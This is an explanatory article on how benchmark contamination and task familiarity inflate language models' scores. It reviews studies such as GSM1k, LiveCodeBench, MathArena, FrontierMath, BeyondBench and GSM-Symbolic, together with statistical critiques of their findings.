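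They also tried five harder tests. After practice, the newer models' lead was at most 0.2 points on MuSR and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with restricted access. Leaderboard organisers had picked both partly because they were unlikely to have leaked, so practice can affect scores even when the test itself is kept out of the training data. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the lead fell to 1.5 points and was no longer significant. A significant lead remained on MMLU-Pro and on the hardest MATH problems. Part of it may be due to poorly matched practice, since MMLU-Pro has ten options per question and the practice questions mostly had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the lead shrank from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant.

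Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues would let every model practise before it is tested. They compare the situation to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. When every model practised first, models moved by an average of 7.7 places out of 56 in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved by 21.

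### Problems with equal practice

The result can depend on the practice material. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small Qwen model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning data sets, and its score on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the data set. They therefore proposed a method that needs only one solved example. The model first learns the format through reinforcement learning on that example. It then attempts each test question many times, and further training rewards its most common answer, without using the answer key.

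Researchers gave equal practice on the task to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to models that others had built from it to reason better. According to the original reports, those models led the base model by 27 points on average. After equal practice the lead almost disappeared, though DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from the solutions of a much stronger model, kept a consistent advantage. Much of the reported progress therefore came from familiarity with the task, but at least one training method had added something that practice couldn't.

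Another possible explanation for the MATH-500 result is that the base model caught up partly by recalling memorised answers more reliably. Wu and colleagues had found signs that Qwen2.5 had memorised much of that test, and rewarding a model's most frequent answer reinforces answers it is already confident in. But memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Wang and Heckel found a similar pattern on AIME 2025, where Wu and colleagues had found no signs of memorisation.

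Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) report in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* that equal practice also makes different tests agree more about which models are best. In a summary of that work, Zhang (2026) gives an average rank correlation of only 0.52 between benchmarks under ordinary testing, which means that two benchmarks put about three in four pairs of models in the same order. Developers might also have less reason to tune for the test. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) proves that current benchmarks give developers no Nash equilibrium, a situation in which none of them could do better by changing strategy alone. Under mild conditions, tuning every model before the test creates an equilibrium in which models are ranked by their underlying quality. However, testers need to be able to train the models, which outsiders can't do when the parameters are secret.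 Training also takes a lot of computing, and fine-tuning the 56 models took about 10,000 hours on high-end processors.

### From small open models to the largest

The contamination experiments used models of up to 31 billion parameters, and most used far smaller ones. Their point estimates shouldn't be applied to the leading commercial models, where the effects could be larger or smaller. Schaeffer and colleagues found that larger models benefited more from a given number of copies of the test questions, but that fresh data also reduced this benefit more readily in larger models. Leading developers train on more fresh data than any of these experiments used, and their data probably contain more duplicates too.

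How much contamination can raise a score also depends on what the model can already do. If a model solves 97% of new school mathematics problems, recall can add at most 3 points to its GSM8K score. On a test where it would solve only 40% of new questions, recall could add up to 60. Contamination is therefore a poor explanation for strong models' high scores on easy tests, but it could seriously distort their scores on hard ones.

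Reinforcement learning adds further uncertainty, because leading developers rely on it heavily. Kocyigit and Yildirim's results suggest that it turns leaked questions into more general skill as models grow, but that trend comes from two sizes in each of two model families. The evidence on training on the test task covers larger models, up to 70 billion parameters, but those models date from mid-2024 or earlier. DeepSeek-R1-Distill's lasting lead is a reason not to assume that such training explains as much of the progress of later models. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against reading their results as a debunking of language models, and describe the benchmark gains as partly shallow rather than illusory.

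## Newly written, dated and secret test questions

Outsiders cannot search a commercial model's training data or retrain the model with and without leaked test questions, but they can test it on questions that were not in its training data. Such a fresh test uses questions that were written after the model's training ended or that have never been published. A model that had been recalling answers to an old test should do worse on a fresh one, provided the two tests are equally hard, which is difficult to arrange.

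### Rebuilding ImageNet

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt two image recognition tests that had been in heavy use for almost a decade, ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes). They drew new pictures from the original sources and repeated the original labelling procedures to produce 10,000 new test images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. Models were less accurate on the new images than on the original tests, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.

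Their worry was that developers had spent years choosing models by their scores on the same test images, so that the models suited those images better than others like them. They split the fall into three parts, written here in terms of accuracy *A*:

$$A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{old}} - A_{D})}_{\text{overfitting}} + \underbrace{(A_{D} - A_{D'})}_{\text{difficulty}} + \underbrace{(A_{D'} - A_{\text{new}})}_{\text{chance}}$$

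*D* stands for all the images the original procedure could have produced, and *D′* for all the images the rebuilt procedure could have produced. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for at most about one percentage point of the drop in accuracy. The rest had to come from overfitting or harder images.

A single model's scores can't separate these two, so Recht and colleagues compared many models. Recent models had the most past results to build on, so overfitting should have hurt them most, and part of their lead should have disappeared on the new images. Instead, ImageNet accuracy in per cent closely followed

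$$A_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,A_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

The ranking of the models hardly changed between the old test and the new one. Two models that scored 70% and 80% on the old test would score about 57.5% and 68.6% on the new one, so the better model's lead would grow slightly.

The evidence better fits the explanation that the new images were harder. Paid workers label ImageNet by looking at a grid of photographs and selecting those that show a given object. Nearly the same share of workers had selected the new images as the old ones (73% against 71%). When the researchers built another version from the images that workers selected most often, 93% of the time on average, the models scored 2 points higher than on the original test. This seemingly minor change in how images were chosen raised scores by 14 points from one new version to the other.

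The matching also had a statistical flaw, according to *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020). The selection rates were estimates from about ten workers per image. If seven out of ten select a photograph, the true rate may be only 60%. When most candidates are worse than the original images, matching on these estimates admits too many images whose rates were overestimated by chance, which makes the new test harder than it appears. With only five workers per image, the gap in accuracy widened from 12 to 14 points. Any new test matched to an old one using noisy measures of difficulty runs the same risk.

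### How GSM1k matches GSM8K

Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI followed the model of Recht's study when they commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, then wrote a new one that took that many steps. The instructions banned paraphrasing and chatbots. In one of the new problems, Marge earns $15 an hour, works 30 hours a week and wants a car that costs $3,600, and the question is how many weeks she needs to work (8).

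The writers produced 2,108 problems. Other workers then solved each one without seeing the answer, and the company discarded any whose answers differed, leaving 1,419. A final audit left 1,375. Models tend to do worse with large numbers, so the researchers also dropped problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K. The annotators earned about $180,000 in total.

Zhang and colleagues compared the finished sets in two tests with people. In the first, people saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k and tried to pick the odd one out. They succeeded in 21.83% of 1,205 attempts, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. The standard error is about 1.2 points, so chance could explain the difference. In the second, 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k, and Zhang and colleagues suggested that GSM1k may be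 slightly easier.

The timed check is weaker than it sounds. The two averages have standard deviations of 0.93 and 1.11, so their difference of 0.29 has a standard error of about 0.39 if the runs are treated as independent. The data are compatible with people being a tenth slower on GSM1k. The check also measures speed, which is not the same as accuracy. The researchers also tested old models that could not have seen GSM8K, but one of them, GPT-2 XL, solved less than 1% of either set.

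The main results are better evidence that GSM1k is about as hard as GSM8K. Several developers' models, at many levels of ability, did about equally well on both sets. If GSM1k were several points harder, all of these models should have scored lower on it.

### Which models fell

The table gives some of the scores that Zhang and colleagues measured between April and July 2024.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change (points) |
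|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd (Mistral 7B) | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | −6.3 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0% | 75.5% | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3% | 85.4% | +0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

For a model that scores around 75%, chance alone could produce a gap of about 3.4 points, so many of the smaller drops may be due to chance, though the largest are real. Zhang and colleagues therefore put more weight on patterns within model families. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, while GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop.

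Individual figures also depend on the prompt, so one model's gap on one prompt is weak evidence. When the researchers repeated the test with worked examples from outside GSM8K, Llama 3 8B's drop shrank from 5.4 points to 1.3, and one version of Phi-3 Medium went from a 4.4-point drop to a slight rise. DeepSeek-Math's GSM8K score jumped from 18.7% to 76.0%, presumably because the first prompt had led it to write answers in a form that the program couldn't read. Its 3-point rise on the new problems became a 6-point fall. Math-Shepherd dropped about 7 points with both prompts.

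To test whether memorization explained the drops, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each open model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test, averaged per character. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops. The paper's abstract gives the squared rank correlation as 0.36, but the main text gives 0.36 as the correlation itself, with a *p*-value of 0.03. If the main text is right, the square is only about 0.13, and most of the variation between models has some other source.

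Math-Shepherd and the Llemma models were exceptions. Math-Shepherd's score fell a long way, although the model assigned the test text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scored individual solution steps, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this second model passed on information about GSM8K solutions. The Llemma models assigned the text a high probability, but their scores hardly fell, and their developers had reported a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Besides leaks, the researchers suggest two other causes for the drops in score. Developers may have collected training data much like the benchmark, or chosen the final version of a model by its GSM8K score.

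### Why the strongest models held up

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the frontier result. Strong models may reason well enough to solve new problems even if they have seen the old ones, or their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully. They lean towards the first because Mistral Large was, they say, the only model in its family whose score did not drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Their results weaken this argument, since the score of one version of Mistral 7B Instruct fell by only 0.9 points.

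A strong model could have memorized some GSM8K answers and still score about as well on GSM1k, because it can solve most new problems anyway. If a model recalls a share *m* of the answers and would solve a share *r* of new problems, recall adds *m*(1 − *r*) to its score. Mistral Medium solved 75.5% of the new problems, 3.5 points below its GSM8K score, which corresponds to recall of about 14% of the test. The same recall would inflate Mistral Large's score by only 2 points, and chance could hide a gap of up to 2.8. GSM1k can't distinguish a strong model with a leak from one without, so the small gaps for frontier models are poor evidence that their developers kept GSM8K out of the training data.

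In Scale AI's *Math*, a leaderboard based on GSM1k, people instead of a program identified each model's final answer. This raised Claude 3 Opus's score from 82.4% to 95.2%, so most of its apparent mistakes were due to answer formatting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led in 2024 with 96.6%, and five models scored above 95%. GSM1k's questions were new, so the models could not have recalled the answers. Most of the rise in GSM8K's top scores since 2021 must therefore come from models getting better at solving problems of this kind.

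Phi-2 also had substantial ability despite its inflated GSM8K score. It scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved half of them, almost as many as Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size.

### What happened to GSM1k

Scale AI promised to publish the full GSM1k set under the permissive MIT licence once three open models of different origins reached 95%, or in June 2025, whichever came first. The company retired the leaderboard in January 2025. The files on its *gsm1k* page on Hugging Face appear to date from around March 2025, before the June deadline. But the licence field is blank, and Braun (2026) still says in *Excess Separability* that others may not redistribute the set.

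GSM1k is therefore a fresh test only for models whose training data end before about spring 2025. Later scores for models from the leading companies are hard to find, probably because top scores already exceed 95%, so developers learn little from the test. Researchers still use it to check smaller models. In *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the SDAR-Chat models, which generate text in blocks rather than one token at a time, scored 2 to 7 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. One with 4 billion parameters scored 86.1% on GSM8K and 82.6% on GSM1k. These drops are about the same size as those in 2024.

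### What a matched test can detect

Recall of particular answers is the most obvious reason a model might do better on old questions than on matched new ones. Braun points out that a gap between GSM8K and GSM1k could also come from imperfect matching, or from the model having adapted to GSM8K's surface conventions, such as its typical phrasing. He proposes training a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart by their text, which takes little compute and no language model. If the classifier does much better than chance, the matching has failed somewhere, even though people couldn't see the difference.

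The opposite error matters more for claims about reasoning. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of grade-school word problems would do as well on GSM1k as on GSM8K, because Scale AI carefully matched the two sets of problems. The newer models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues studied would presumably keep most of the lead they gained from practice. Good results on a matched test rule out recall as the main explanation of a score, but they don't distinguish a general ability from shallow generalisation.

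### Questions dated after training

Commissioning a matched set is expensive, and once it is published, later models may train on it. It is cheaper to use the new questions that people regularly write for other purposes. If testers record when each question appeared, they can test a model using only questions that appeared after its cut-off date, when its training data end.

LiveCodeBench is a collection of programming problems from three competition sites, LeetCode, AtCoder and CodeForces, each stored with its release date. In *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) tested models on problems released from May 2023 to February 2024. A DeepSeek model did much worse on LeetCode problems released after August 2023, and GPT-4o did worse on those released from November 2023, its official training cut-off.

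A drop like this could also occur because the later problems were harder. Comparing models with different training cutoffs helps to separate the two explanations. If autumn's problems are 5 points harder than summer's, a model whose training data end in August should fall by 5 points plus whatever recall had added to its summer score, while a model whose data run to November should fall by only 5. Subtracting the second fall from the first cancels out the change in difficulty and leaves an estimate of recall. The DeepSeek model and GPT-4o fell at different times, each near its own cutoff, which harder problems alone would not explain. Scores on AtCoder problems, though, were fairly steady across the months, so the pattern on LeetCode was not general.

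Dated tests need constant updates. In September 2026, *USA* (2026), a study of training methods for language agents, used a LiveCodeBench release with 1,055 problems, the latest from April 2025. A model with training data from 2026 could have seen all of them in training. The regularly updated LiveBench covers mathematics and data analysis as well as programming.

Mathematics competitions also supply new questions. For MathArena, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) run models on each new competition within hours or days of its end, before a developer could plausibly have trained on it. Organisers also check that their problems are original. GPT-5 averaged 91.3% across four 2025 competitions and scored 95.0% on one of them, AIME, where the top 1% of human entrants scored 84.4%. The leaderboard marks any model released after a competition, since its training data may include the problems.

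The researchers also compared the 2024 and 2025 versions of AIME, using human results to adjust for possible differences in difficulty. For example, if the top 10% of entrants score 60% one year and 50% the next, a model with the same two scores has performed equally well relative to humans. Many models scored higher on the 2024 exam than this adjustment would predict, often by 10 to 20 points, and QwQ-Preview-32B did so by about 40. The excess was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent competition, as one would expect if the training data contained fewer copies of its problems.

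The adjustment assumes that problems that are harder for people are harder for models to the same degree. The samples are also tiny. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the difference between two years' scores has a standard error of around 9 points for a model that scores about 85%. Balunovic and colleagues ask each question four times and count every answer as a separate observation, but repeated attempts at one problem don't measure how the model would do on others. Many models exceeded the prediction, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they all took the same 60 problems. If the 2024 exam happened to suit language models, every model would have benefited. The 40-point excess is much too large to explain this way, but the usual excess of 10 to 20 points is only suggestive.

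Even new competitions can include problems similar to older ones. The researchers searched the web for earlier versions of the 2025 problems and found similar ones for 8 of the 30 in AIME and 1 of the 30 in HMMT. Most of these problems were easy, and the researchers judged the effect on scores to be small.

### When the drop disappears

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, found that whether scores drop after a model's training cut-off depends on how testers write the questions. They had OpenAI's o4-mini write 1,643 multi-step problems from theorems in mathematics and physics preprints dated May 2023 to June 2025, and gave them to eight models. They also made fill-in-the-blank questions by removing phrases from the abstracts of such papers. A further set covered dated news events from Wikipedia, both in the original wording and as reworded by o4-mini.

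| Questions | Models | Change after the cut-off (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step physics problems | 8 | +0.4 to +5.9 |
| Blanks in abstracts | 3 | −0.7 to −2.3 |
| News events, original wording | 3 | −1.0 to −7.6 |
| News events, reworded | 3 | −5.0 to +2.8 |

Across both subjects, the models did 2.2 points *better* on the multi-step problems from after their cut-offs. The researchers can't fully explain this, but suggest that the growing number of preprints contains more trivial results, which would make the questions easier. If so, the change in difficulty was about as large as the drops on the abstracts, which makes those drops hard to interpret.

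Zhang, Dev and colleagues also had o4-mini rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same programs would still solve them. On the original problems, GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored clearly lower on those published after their training cut-offs, but this drop did not appear on the rewritten versions. The researchers conclude that such drops are a fragile sign of contamination. But their result also supports the original diagnosis of contamination. If the later problems had just been harder, they should have stayed harder after rewriting, since the solutions were the same. If the models had recalled the older problems by their wording, rewriting would be expected to remove the drop. This is not proof, because rewriting might also have made some problems clearer or more confusing.

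A further experiment supports the same reading. The researchers took 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI, and estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced each answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of multi-step problems. A model can therefore have trained on the source of a question and still show no drop in score, and the researchers warn against treating a steady score as proof of clean data.

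### Secret tests

A test can stay fresh for longer if its makers never publish it, because secrecy should keep copies off the web. A secret test can still become saturated, as at least some private benchmarks have.

Secret questions can leak during testing because they have to be sent to the model. To test commercial models, Zhang and colleagues had to send GSM1k to the companies' servers. They believed that companies don't usually train on such traffic, but as a precaution they held back a few finished problems from everyone. If a later model did well on the problems that had been sent and poorly on the others, that would suggest a leak, although so few problems could reveal only a large one.

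Scores leak information too. Suppose that a developer makes *k* versions of a model, all equally good, submits each to a secret test and announces the best result. The winner's score is too high on average, by at most

$$\text{SE}\,\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

where SE is the standard error of one score. With 100 versions that would each score about 85% on a test the size of GSM1k, the bound is 3.1 points. With ten versions that would each score about 50% on a test of 50 questions, it is 15 points. Actual inflation is usually smaller, because versions of one model make many of the same mistakes. But no question has to leave the tester's computer for it to happen.

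Evidence is mixed on how much repeated use of a test inflates scores. Recht and colleagues found no sign that years of repeated testing on ImageNet had eroded newer models' lead over older ones. They suggest that developers had learned too little from each result to exploit the test, or that the models developers could build were too similar for selection to do much harm. They couldn't rule out that repeated testing had inflated every model's score by the same amount. Language models may be more vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues tested lesser-known models from near the top of a public leaderboard for open models, and many did substantially worse on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Keeping a test secret and limiting submissions would at least slow developers' ability to exploit it.

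Secrecy also means that outsiders have to trust whoever holds the questions. They can't check the answer key, repeat the test or see who else has had access. Balunovic and colleagues raise these objections to FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. They also note that some organisations have received access that others have not.

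The organisation was OpenAI, which had paid for the problems and could see most of them, with their solutions. Epoch AI disclosed this only in December 2024, around the time OpenAI announced a record score of about 25% for its o3 model. Epoch AI later said that OpenAI had agreed orally not to train on the material, and that Epoch AI was holding back some problems OpenAI had not seen.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. But a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, for example by using it to choose between training methods or to decide what other data to collect. Competitors without access can't do this. A score announced by a developer with access is therefore weaker evidence than the same score from one that has never seen the questions. Held-back problems are the right remedy if there are enough of them. On 50 problems, a score of 25% has a standard error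 of 6 percentage points, so only severe inflation would be detectable.

Braun recommends that benchmark makers set aside a random part of their questions at the start and release it separately, or only on request. The public and reserved parts would then differ only by chance, so benchmark makers would not need to hire new writers, estimate difficulty or argue about whether the two parts match. These were the main weaknesses of both the new ImageNet images and GSM1k.

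### Tests generated at the moment of use

Test makers can also avoid keeping secrets by publishing the program that writes the questions and running it afresh for each test. BeyondBench (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, ICLR 2026) does this for 44 kinds of task in 117 variations. The easy tasks involve arithmetic and basic statistics, and the middle group consists of number sequences. The hard ones include NP-complete problems, for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly but no known method finds one quickly in every case. A program also checks the answers, which avoids errors in a hand-written answer key.

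Each task has more than 10¹⁵ possible versions. If a developer trained a model on a billion of them, a randomly drawn test question would have at most a one-in-a-million chance of being among them. Recall of stored answers therefore cannot explain a good score.

Srivastava and colleagues tested 101 models. On the hard tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56.2%, Qwen2.5-72B 33.4% and Llama 3.3 70B 27.2%, and scores fell sharply as the problems became more complex. The researchers conclude that models have consistent weaknesses in reasoning. But some of the fall may be due to the amount of work involved, which can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. A person with pen and paper would also give up or make mistakes. Without tools, overall accuracy fell by 16.8% for GPT-5 and by 44.0% for the much smaller GPT-5 nano. With tools, a model can write a short program to do the search, which tests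 a different skill from working through the steps. The tested models are well behind current ones, so these scores are a poor guide to what models can do now.

A weakness of the method is that anyone can download the generator, so a developer could use it to produce unlimited practice material with correct answers. A model trained on that material could have learned from semantic duplicates of the test questions without having seen the questions themselves.

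## Altered versions of known questions

When testers can't get new questions, they can alter existing ones. In the GSM8K problem about Natalia's clips, a pupil who can work out that 48 and 24 make 72 can also work out that 62 and 31 make 93, but a pupil who has only memorised "72" will get the altered problem wrong. So if a change leaves the reasoning the same, a model that reasons should score the same. A lower score suggests that the model relied on something specific to the original question.

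Pure memorisation shows up clearly in such a test. When Schaeffer and colleagues changed the numbers in the MATH problems their small models had memorised, accuracy fell to almost zero. Larger models usually fall much less, and the cause is harder to identify because the changed questions may also be more difficult. Let *m* and *r* again be the shares of the original questions that a model can recall and could solve without recall, and let *r′* be the share of the altered questions it solves. If recall is no help with the altered questions, the score falls by

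$$m(1-r) + (r - r')$$

When a model scores lower on altered questions, the drop may come from its having memorized the originals, from the altered questions being harder, or from both. Testers see only the total drop, so they can attribute it to memory only if they have good reason to think that the altered questions are as easy as the originals.

As with GSM1k, a steady score counts against recall of particular answers but can't rule out narrow practice.

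### Turning a problem into a template

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), produced at Apple, is the best-known altered test. In one of the GSM8K problems it uses, a woman gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She then buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total number of toys to 62, and the question is how many balls were in the tube. The answer is 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14.

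The template replaces the name and the numbers with variables. With *x* blocks, *y* animals, *z* rings and a total of *t*, the answer is always *t* − *x* − *y* − *z*. The template requires *x*, *y* and *z* to be between 5 and 100, *t* between 100 and 500, and the answer between 85 and 200. A program then fills in random values. The first variant below comes from the data set, and the second is made up but follows the same rules.

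- Valeria has 71 blocks, 47 animals and 30 rings, and the balls bring the total to 238. The answer is 238 − 71 − 47 − 30 = 90.
- Omar has 40 blocks, 25 animals and 20 rings, and the balls bring the total to 200. The answer is 200 − 40 − 25 − 20 = 115.

Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote templates for 100 problems from GSM8K's test set and generated 50 variants from each, for a total of 5,000 questions. They checked ten variants of every template by hand and reviewed any question that fewer than two models had solved. They tested 25 models. Most were open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, and four came from OpenAI.

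### New names, new numbers and extra clauses

The table gives some of the scores. The last two columns are for variants with further changes.

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
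| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The researchers reported that 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the variants. Changing only the names made little difference to average scores, while changing the numbers lowered them more. Scores also varied between the 50 sets of variants. Phi-3.5-mini's highest and lowest scores were about 15 points apart.

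The small models' scores dropped steeply with each clause added to a problem, but o1-preview's hardly changed. In one template, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute, falling to $0.50 after ten minutes, so a 60-minute call costs $31. One added clause cuts the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which lowers the total to $24. A second takes 25% off bills above $10, which lowers it further to $18.

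Mirzadeh and colleagues define reasoning as taking logical steps towards a novel goal, so repeating steps seen before doesn't count. They hypothesise that language models can't reason in this sense and instead imitate the reasoning steps in their training data, a process they compare to "sophisticated pattern matching".

The lower scores on problems with extra clauses are weak evidence that models had memorised the originals. Extra clauses add steps, and anyone who sometimes makes mistakes will make more of them in a longer problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that accuracy fell faster with each added clause, but they acknowledge that a clause doesn't always add exactly one step. Careless arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, though. On the problems with two extra clauses, Gemma 2 9B got 97.1% of its written calculations right. If a solution takes eight calculations, arithmetic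 slips alone would leave it with a score of about 79%, but it scored 41.8%, so it must often have misjudged what to calculate. That is a weakness in reasoning, but it has nothing to do with whether the model had memorised the original problem.

### Is the fall on new numbers real?

Desi Ivanova and two co-authors questioned whether most models' scores had fallen at all when the problems' names and numbers were changed, in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), a post in the blog series of ICLR, a machine learning conference. Mirzadeh and colleagues' significance test had treated each model's score on the 100 original problems as exact. A score of 88% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so chance could explain Phi-3.5-mini's fall from 88.0% to 82.1%.

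Under a statistical test that allowed for this, 21 of the 25 models showed no significant difference between originals and variants. Three did significantly worse on the variants, and the base version of Llama 3 8B did significantly better. The critics then looked for a general trend using one model from each of seven families. The drop in scores was just significant with the largest model from each family (*p* = 0.047) and not quite significant with the smallest (*p* = 0.078).

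The original toy problem could not have come from its own template, because its total of 62 and its answer of 14 are both below the permitted minimum. The template therefore produces larger numbers, which are harder to add. The ICLR Blogposts analysis estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 86.6% of the time with numbers close to the original ones and 82.1% of the time with the template's. That 4.5-point difference is most of the model's overall fall of 5.9 points. However, the estimate comes from a single template and from bare sums such as 147 + 562. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the same calculation gave a difference of only 0.8 points.

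In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results would not be significant under the critics' assumptions, but rejected those assumptions. They argued that when only the names in a school problem change, a person should solve either every version or none, depending on whether they understand it. Gemma 2 9B solved some versions of a problem and failed others. This inconsistency is a fair reason to criticize the model's reliability, but it isn't evidence of memorization in particular, since a model that can solve a problem by reasoning but makes a mistake one time in five would produce the same pattern.

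### Why 50 variants are not 50 observations

Neither side's first analysis fully accounted for the similarity between variants of the same problem. Suppose a test has 100 templates, each with 50 variants that differ in names and numbers, and a model always solves 80 templates and always fails the other 20. After the first variant of each template, the other 49 add no information. The usual formula treats all 5,000 questions as independent and gives a standard error of 0.6 points. But for estimating how the model would do on other school problems, the test has effectively only 100 questions, and the standard error is 4 points.

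Real models fall somewhere in between. If marks on variants of the same template have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* templates with *k* variants each are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. With 100 templates, 50 variants and a correlation of 0.5, that is about 196 questions instead of 5,000. Strong models come close to the extreme case. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that for 56 of the 100 templates, Gemma 2 27B got either every version right or every version wrong.

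They retested 20 of the open models with a statistical method that takes account of this. If *p* is the probability that a model answers version *j* of template *i* correctly, they fitted

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 V_{ij} + \beta_2\,\gamma_{ij} + u_i$$

*V* is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, so *β*₁ measures the effect of altering the question. The term *u* allows for some templates being easier for the model than others, and *γ* measures the size of the numbers as the sum of their base-10 logarithms. *γ* is 5.1 for the original toy problem and 7.4 for Valeria's version. The researchers fitted the equation with and without *γ*, each time on 2,000 random resamples of the templates that kept the variants of each problem together.

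Without *γ*, only 8 of the 20 models showed a significant change. When a study tests 20 models, about one will show a significant change by chance. After correction for this, only Microsoft's phi-2 still showed a significant change, with its score falling from 60.0% to 39.7%.

The numbers in the variants were also larger than those in the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range didn't increase significantly. The share of numbers below a given size was up to 12 percentage points lower in the variants. When Długosz and colleagues added *γ* to the equation, the effect of altering the question was no longer statistically significant in four of the eight models.

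Two of the four significant differences in the ICLR Blogposts analysis now seem to come from errors in the original data. Mirzadeh and colleagues listed the same variant score, 25.6%, for Gemma 7B and its instruction-tuned version, although the two had scored 53.8% and 29.3% on the full GSM8K. They also listed 74.6% for both versions of Llama 3 8B. When Długosz and colleagues retested the base models, Gemma 7B scored 48.0% on the original questions and 47.7% on the variants, so its apparent large drop disappeared. Llama 3 8B fell from 55.0% to 47.4%, whereas the earlier figures had shown a large rise.

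The other 12 models may also have been affected. With only 100 original problems, the study could detect only large changes, and every statistically significant fall was at least 6.9 points. Of the 20 models, 19 scored lower on the variants, and the average fall across all 20 was 5.3 points. These results are not independent, because every model answered the same 100 originals, but a small general fall seems more likely than none.

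Changes to the prompt help explain some of the falls. When Długosz and colleagues asked phi-2 for a short program instead of a written solution, so that a computer did the arithmetic, it scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants. It evidently could work out what to calculate in most of the problems it had failed. The size of the numbers didn't explain the fall of Gemma 2 9B's base model from 69.0% to 61.1%, and Długosz and colleagues suspect that learned patterns caused it. But when the worked examples in the prompt listed the given quantities before the solution, the model scored 72.0% on the originals and 71.2% on the variants. The questions were unchanged, so memory of their wording should still have helped with the originals. Whatever caused the gap, the model could solve the variants about as well as the originals when given a suitable prompt.

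Długosz and colleagues didn't retest OpenAI's four models, which were the strongest in the original study. The original figures show little or no drop in those models' scores, and the ICLR Blogposts analysis found no significant difference. Results on the variants with new names and numbers are therefore weak evidence that language models in general can't reason.

### The kiwi problem

Adding an irrelevant clause had a much larger effect. Mirzadeh and colleagues called this version GSM-NoOp because the clause requires no operation. The critics agreed about the effect, and every model did significantly worse in the ICLR Blogposts analysis.

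In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are a bit smaller than average. Size doesn't affect the count, so the total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. In another problem, o1-preview had to work out what a buyer should pay now for school supplies. The problem included the irrelevant fact that prices were 10% lower last year. The model took 10% off the current prices of the erasers and notebooks, and also reduced the price of the paper.

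Adding an irrelevant clause to the problems lowered Phi-3-mini's score the most, from 85% to 18%. Mirzadeh and colleagues report falls of "up to 65%", meaning percentage points, but Phi-3-mini lost almost four-fifths of its original score. Putting eight solved variants of the same problem in the prompt, all without the irrelevant clause, didn't restore Llama 3 8B's score, though some weaker models improved a good deal.

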